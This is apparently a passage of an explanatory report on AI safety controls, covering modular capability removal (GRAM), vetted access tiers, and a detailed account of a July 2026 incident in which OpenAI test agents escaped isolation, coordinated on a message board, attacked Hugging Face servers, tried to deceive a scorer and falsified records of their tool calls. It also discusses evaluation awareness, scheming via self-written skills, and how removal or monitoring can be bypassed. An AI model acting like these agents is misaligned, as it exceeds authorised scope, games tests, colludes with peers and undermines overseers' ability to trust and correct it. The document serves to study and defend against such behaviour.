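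Individual domains differed widely from the averages. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Lisp looks unlike the other code in the training data, whereas cybersecurity papers probably share much of their content with general papers and code about computing. The LoRA version, whose base model had never seen the cybersecurity papers, still scored 0.72 on them, so the high score is due more to the overlap between subjects than to GRAM. Roland and colleagues accept that some dangerous capabilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them cleanly.

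GRAM's modules combined better than LoRA adapters. GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 with the virology module alone to 0.95 with all four domains on, while the LoRA version's score fell from 0.95 to 0.78 when all four adapters were added together. On general text, GRAM's score fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and the LoRA version's fell to 0.76. These tests measured only how well the models predicted text, so they do not show whether combining modules could weaken refusals, as Ding's adapters did.

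Everything so far assumes accurate labels, which a developer may not have for trillions of tokens. Roland and colleagues also tested what happens when half of the labels are removed at random. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model still learned the sensitive material and scored 0.85 on removed domains. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and scored 0.60, apparently because a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Fine-tuning raised GRAM's score to 0.76, which narrowed its advantage. Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. A labelling tool might consistently miss one kind of dangerous text, and nobody has tested GRAM under that condition.

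### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, each time comparing profiles that kept virology and removed the other three domains. The table's first four results columns are compute ratios on the removed domains. The last column, calculated from the sizes of the training sets, compares the attacker's 512 sequences with the text the full model had seen on each domain.

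| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning | Attacker's data as a share of the domain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 22% |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the capabilities they were supposed to lack. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly general language from any text, while larger ones also learn its subject matter, which they cannot learn from other text.

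The improvement after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every model size while the model's own training data grew about a hundredfold. At 50 million parameters, fine-tuning fully restored the removed capability. The trend shows that a fixed amount of data recovers less in a larger model, but not how well an attacker would do if their data grew with the model.

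The ratios are also relative to a baseline that improves with model size. Roland and colleagues note that bigger models are still better at the forgotten domains in absolute terms. A very large model with its virology module off could perform better on virology than a small one with the module on, so a low ratio does not establish that a model is safe to release.

Roland and colleagues ran each method only once at the two largest sizes, and 5 billion parameters is still far below frontier scale. None of the models had been through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the researchers do not know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

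### Tiers that leave the capability in the weights

Commercial developers currently restrict dual-use capabilities differently, through safeguards and vetted access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two models have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version for vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

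Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 has the same ability in its weights. Anthropic considers jailbreaking the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

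OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that advanced cybersecurity work would begin with a small group of testers and then expand through the Daybreak Blue access programme. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI relies on trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and does not mention a version of Astra without the cybersecurity knowledge.

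On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could keep trying until Astra accepted a request, but would still have to get past the classifiers, which these figures do not cover.

These tiers can separate permitted from blocked uses more finely than a module can. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Both tasks use much of the same knowledge, so switching off a cybersecurity module would damage both. Developers can also retrain a classifier after release, but with GRAM they must choose the domains before the main training run. But classifiers stop some legitimate work. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their safeguards will sometimes block harmless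 or defensive requests.

### How removal fares against each threat

Removing a capability works well against careless users, who have nothing to approve and cannot use the capability by accident. But unlike a refusal, removal may give users no sign that anything is missing. With a module off, the story models still wrote fluently, but about something else. If the clinic's provider had switched off virology, a doctor asking about a rare infection might get a confident wrong answer instead of a refusal. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, but the provider could at least tell users which modules are off.

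GRAM should also resist jailbreaks well. A prompt can change h, the input to a layer, but while mᵢ = 0 the term mᵢEᵢ(h) is zero for every h, so no prompt can activate the module. The switch also meets two of Anderson's requirements unusually well, because it operates in every layer on every token and is simple enough to check completely. Checking that the module contains all of the capability is much harder. A jailbreaker can still reach whatever the core has learned, which may be a lot in cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues expect removal to protect against jailbreaks better than refusals or classifiers, but they did not test any.

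A user could also supply the missing knowledge. Commenters on LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues also posted their work, discussed whether GRAM remains useful once models can work out or relearn what they lack. One commenter considered a user who feeds a model huge amounts of virology in the prompt, and argued that removal still helps because the user has to provide all that text and the provider can watch for it. A simpler way around GRAM would be to steal or borrow an account with the module turned on, which would also defeat the tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

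The switch offers no protection against an operator who holds all the weights. Like someone who runs an image model at home, they can change the software, and here they only need to change a 0 to a 1. Roland and colleagues showed that gradually raising a module's weight from 0 to 1 restores the capability to about the baseline's level without affecting general performance. A thief who copies the full model from the provider can make the same change. OpenAI lists stronger protection and encryption of weights among the steps it took while developing Astra.

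If the developer instead deletes the module before handing over the weights, as Roland and colleagues suggest for open releases, the operator has no switch to change and must teach the model the missing subject. For an open model, this is an advantage over refusals and classifiers, which the operator can remove while keeping the capability.

The size of that advantage depends on the attacker's resources. Roland and colleagues say their 512-sequence test models a limited adversary, and they expect an attacker with substantially more data or compute to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. Their LoRA comparison suggests that a little more may be enough. They started with an 800-million-parameter model trained without the sensitive data, added one adapter per domain, and reached an average score of 0.98 on the domains they kept. They trained the virology adapter on roughly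 80 million tokens, half of them general text. That total is about 0.5% of the base model's training data. An attacker with the same papers could train a similar adapter for a released model whose virology module the developer had deleted.

The virology papers came from Europe PMC, an open repository, so an attacker could gather them without serious difficulty. Deletion should protect better when the material is secret or hard to collect. Prediction scores also do not measure whether an attacker's adapter would give the model practical skill, such as the ability to guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

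Nobody has tested GRAM on a scheming model, so the argument that it would help is inferred from its design. Unlike a refusal, a missing module does not depend on the model's cooperation, because a model that lacks detailed knowledge of virology cannot use that knowledge for any aim, hidden or not. The provider would not need to detect the scheming or identify the model's goals.

This inference holds only if the model cannot reach the switch. The software that sets m would have to run where the model's tools cannot access it, and agents have already gone beyond the scope their developers set. Keeping the module's weights on a separate machine would be safer than relying on a setting. The provider would also have to stop the model from passing questions to another copy of itself that has the module switched on.

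The model must also be unable to relearn the removed material. An agent that can search the web can read virology papers, keep notes for later sessions and perhaps train its own adapter. Blocking all of this would make the agent much less useful for ordinary work.

Even when both conditions hold, GRAM removes only subjects that a developer can label in the training data. A scheming model would rely on planning, persuasion and general programming, which customers also pay for, and there is no obvious set of documents to route into a module for deception.

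## A model that works against its own controls

Nobody can remove every capability a scheming model might use, so operators also have to rely on controls that the model may try to defeat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents defeated several such controls during a test. They escaped the environment meant to isolate them and attacked the model repository Hugging Face.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, alongside *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information.

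### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and return a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

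There had been warnings since May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of that service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The service went down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July.

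| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent stuck on its task starts a new message board, and over 50 others join within hours |
| 9 | A second agent with a larger budget takes over much of the coordination |
| 10 | Agents try to reach private datasets on Hugging Face |
| 11 | The attack begins in earnest, and about 700 agents take part |
| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators; METR does not know why |
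| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents wanted passing scores, and many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

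(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

The two reports differ on why the agents turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

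### Cheating, overreach and scheming

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Exceeding authorised scope means doing, for whatever reason, something the people in charge have not allowed. An agent can do either openly. Scheming involves pursuing an aim the developers did not intend while concealing that aim or resisting control.

The incident clearly involved reward hacking and exceeding scope. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although at least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) was milder, quoting a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both descriptions can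 be true, because an agent can knowingly exceed its scope without wanting to do damage.

Whether the agents were scheming depends on the definition of scheming, but they worked against their isolation and tried to deceive a scorer, which is enough to include them in a threat model. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls, though all the falsifications METR found were small-scale tests.

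The incident is not enough to show that the model has a lasting aim that it hides from one task to the next. The agents wrote openly about their deceptions in their chains of thought, and in the cases METR examined, they meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Their interest in Hugging Face also depended on its usefulness for the test. One coordinator hoped the company's servers might be connected to the programs it had to exploit, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

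A desire for a high score doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour, because some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the unofficial communication grew out of that training.

There is better evidence for a lasting habit than for a lasting aim. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that, as training went on, agents cheated more and more often probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it but had no proper way to set the time. It gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Erasing the first message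 board did not remove the habit. The research model had trained while agents were using that board, and agents running the model built another within three days of the new service going live.

### What stops counting as evidence

An operator who trusts a model can ask it what it did, test how it behaves and use it to check other models. If the model may be working against the controls, none of these gives independent evidence. Each can still reveal a problem, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

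Self-reports are the clearest example of a control that a model can work against. The introspection adapters described earlier produce many false reports even about models that have no reason to mislead anyone, and a scheming model has a reason to give a reassuring answer. Claude Code's auto mode avoids part of this problem by hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier.

Records of a model's actions are better evidence only if the model can't change them. MI9's comparisons and Metere's audit would fail if the model could write false entries. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found falsified outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless the two concern different records or different attempts. A component outside the agent's reach should write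 the clinic's log to storage that nobody can overwrite.

The operator may also want a model to help run the layer, since no person can read millions of actions. METR had the same difficulty and delegated much of its analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, an agent under investigation had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given it an innocent description. The analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no outright lie by the analysing agents but says it can't rule one out.

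Suppose the clinic's gate misses 5% of harmful actions and a second model, reviewing what passes, also misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful actions get through both. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 5%. If the reviewer cooperated with the agent, it could pass everything that reached it. Using models from different developers might make their errors less alike, but it doesn't guarantee independence.

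The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a gap in a control, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds it is 1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%. Agents that share a message board need only one success, because the rest can copy it. OpenAI concludes that defenders should expect agents to share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed separately. A test of one agent in one session can't measure the risk from many agents working together.

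### Good behaviour in tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, makes good test results harder to interpret. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured its effect in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model.

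The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising tests. The 0.4% figure may underestimate how often the model would act covertly when it thinks nobody is testing it.

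Suppose 5% of models have a hidden aim, and models without one pass every test. A model with a hidden aim recognises each test with probability r. It always behaves well when it recognises the test, and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. Its chance of passing one test is therefore 1 − 0.2(1 − r), which gives the following results for 50 independent tests.

| Chance of recognising each test | Chance of passing all 50 | Chance of a hidden aim, given 50 passes |
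|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 36% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 4.5% |

If the model recognises 99% of tests, 50 perfect results barely reduce the original 5%. More tests would help only if some of them were hard to recognise, and the operator usually doesn't know the recognition rate, r.

In the July incident, the agents knew they were in a test and misbehaved anyway. They had read the ExploitGym paper and, based on it, expected a scorer to read their actions, so they tried to disguise them. They seemed unconcerned about their chains of thought. So a model that recognises a test may behave well, or it may concentrate on whatever it thinks the test measures. Designers of a permission layer should expect models to adapt to it in the same way, even when the models are wrong about how it works.

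Tests can also mislead even when a model does not recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. The model did not need to hide anything, because a short test may give a persistent model too little time to go wrong.

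### Skills an agent writes for itself

An agent that writes its own skills can change what it will do in later sessions. Earlier examples went wrong by accident, as when Shao and colleagues' agents reused a flawed tool for removing names from data. A scheming model could introduce such a flaw on purpose. It would have more control over the result than an outside publisher, because it writes the instructions and the manifest and may also write the tests and the description that a reviewer reads.

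Suppose the clinic's agent often prepares insurance letters and proposes a skill for the job. In the manifest, it requests access to patient records and outgoing email, and the task needs both. It also includes ten test letters, all correct. A reviewer who runs only those tests learns how the skill behaves in cases the agent chose. If the agent can also sign and register the skill, no independent check has taken place.

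Agents used the July message board to publish tools, and the agent that founded it passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. A shared store of self-written skills would let agents do both with the operator's approval. One session could then leave instructions that look like harmless documentation to a reviewer but that a later session of the same model would understand. METR noticed that agents often understood messages on the board that seemed too short to make sense without context, perhaps because the writer and reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

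Metere's verification rules cover self-written skills too, but against a scheming model the clinic would need stricter ones.

1. The agent may propose a skill but has no access to the signing key or the registry.
2. Someone else writes the tests, and the agent never sees them.
3. The skill can never receive more permissions than the capability profile of the session that uses it.
4. A new skill stays in the session that created it until a reviewer approves it for others.
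5. The registry records which session wrote each skill, so the clinic can withdraw all of them if that session turns out to have misbehaved.

These rules remove much of the convenience that makes self-written skills attractive, because the agent can't use an improvement elsewhere until somebody has reviewed it. They also don't ensure that two approved skills are safe together. A scheming model could split a harmful procedure across several skills, as Ding split one between adapters.

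### Aims outside the Assistant persona

Activation capping keeps a model's internal state close to its Assistant persona. Whether this also restrains the model's aims depends on where those aims come from. Anthropic's paper on persona selection proposes that a model learns from human text to play many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper leaves open whether a model could also have aims that do not belong to any persona.

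If all of a model's aims belong to the character it is playing, keeping it in the Assistant character should also limit what it pursues. But the model might have aims of its own and treat the Assistant as a role. The cap would then keep the model in that role without affecting those aims.

The cap adds δv to the activations, where v is a unit vector in the Assistant direction and δ is the shortfall along v that the cap corrects. Suppose a hidden aim corresponds to another unit vector, g. The cap changes the projection onto g by δ(v·g). With δ = 1.5 and v·g = 0.1, the change is only 0.15, and it is zero if the directions are at right angles. If the model already looks like the Assistant, δ is zero and the cap does nothing. This is only an approximation because later layers may mix the two directions, and nobody knows whether an aim has a single direction.

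The July agents fit either explanation. They gave themselves names, called themselves a collective and greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", which suggests a character some distance from the usual Assistant. But METR's account of why they joined the attack includes a wish to help one another, and helpfulness is a central trait of the Assistant. METR worked from messages and transcripts, which do not show the activations needed to test either explanation. One could train a model with a known hidden aim and test whether the cap suppresses the aim or only changes the model's manner. Until somebody runs that test, an operator has no good reason to count the cap as a defence against scheming.

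### What developers say they must show

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to argue, in structured documentation, that a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The proposal borrows the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term goal because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

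Several of the guidelines respond directly to the July incident. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they ask developers to

- clean the training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment,
- have models attack the sandbox and every service that the trained model could touch, in order to find gaps,
- monitor actions live and store transcripts where nobody can alter them,
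- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress,
- keep chains of thought hidden from automatic graders, so that training does not teach models to disguise their reasoning.

The threshold for test recognition is meant to address the problem in the table above, but a developer can apply it only to recognition they can detect. A model that recognised tests without saying so could stay below the threshold.

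IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. That rule would not have helped on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert and judged that the run could continue.

These guidelines cover training but not deployment, where a permission layer operates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) addresses later stages, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolation and gives frontier models no live internet access in training. It has built a control that stops a research model's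 output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project to implement its own. This comes closer to Anderson's requirement that no program should escape the check.

OpenAI's leaders have since suggested shared limits on how capable systems may become. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify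 the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

A safety case for the clinic's permission layer would have to show that the agent cannot reach the permission list, the signing keys or the log, and that every action passes through the gate. It would also have to identify which parts of the argument still hold if the model is trying to make the case look good. Test scores and the model's explanations could support the case, but they could not be its only evidence.

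### How seriously to take the threat

The July incident arguably makes models look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also happened without the safeguards that customers get. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions used in its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

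These findings are more reassuring about products than about a scheming model. The instructions work only if the model follows them. The monitor reads the model's reasoning, which the July agents made no effort to hide. OpenAI evaluated the monitor after the event, against agents that had not tried to evade it. OpenAI was also assessing its own safeguards.

Treating every model as an adversary is also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A clinic whose agent sorts appointment letters could reasonably spend its limited budget on guarding against user mistakes and malicious skills first. Spending more to guard against the model itself is easier to justify when the agent has more access or works unsupervised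 for longer.

The published evidence may also understate the threat. METR warns that its AI analysts tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about, so its report may present the agents' deceptions too charitably. METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

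After OpenAI had tightened its controls, a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research then found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

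OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It said in November that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is evidence of overreach but not of a hidden aim. It is also evidence that a developer's tests can catch a problem before release, at least when the model does not conceal it.

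The disagreement about hidden aims matters less for a permission layer than it first appears. The July agents got past several controls because they had a task they could not complete and enough time to look for another way. They did not need a lasting plan. A layer that relies on the agent's goodwill could fail in the same circumstances, even if the agent had no aim beyond finishing the task.
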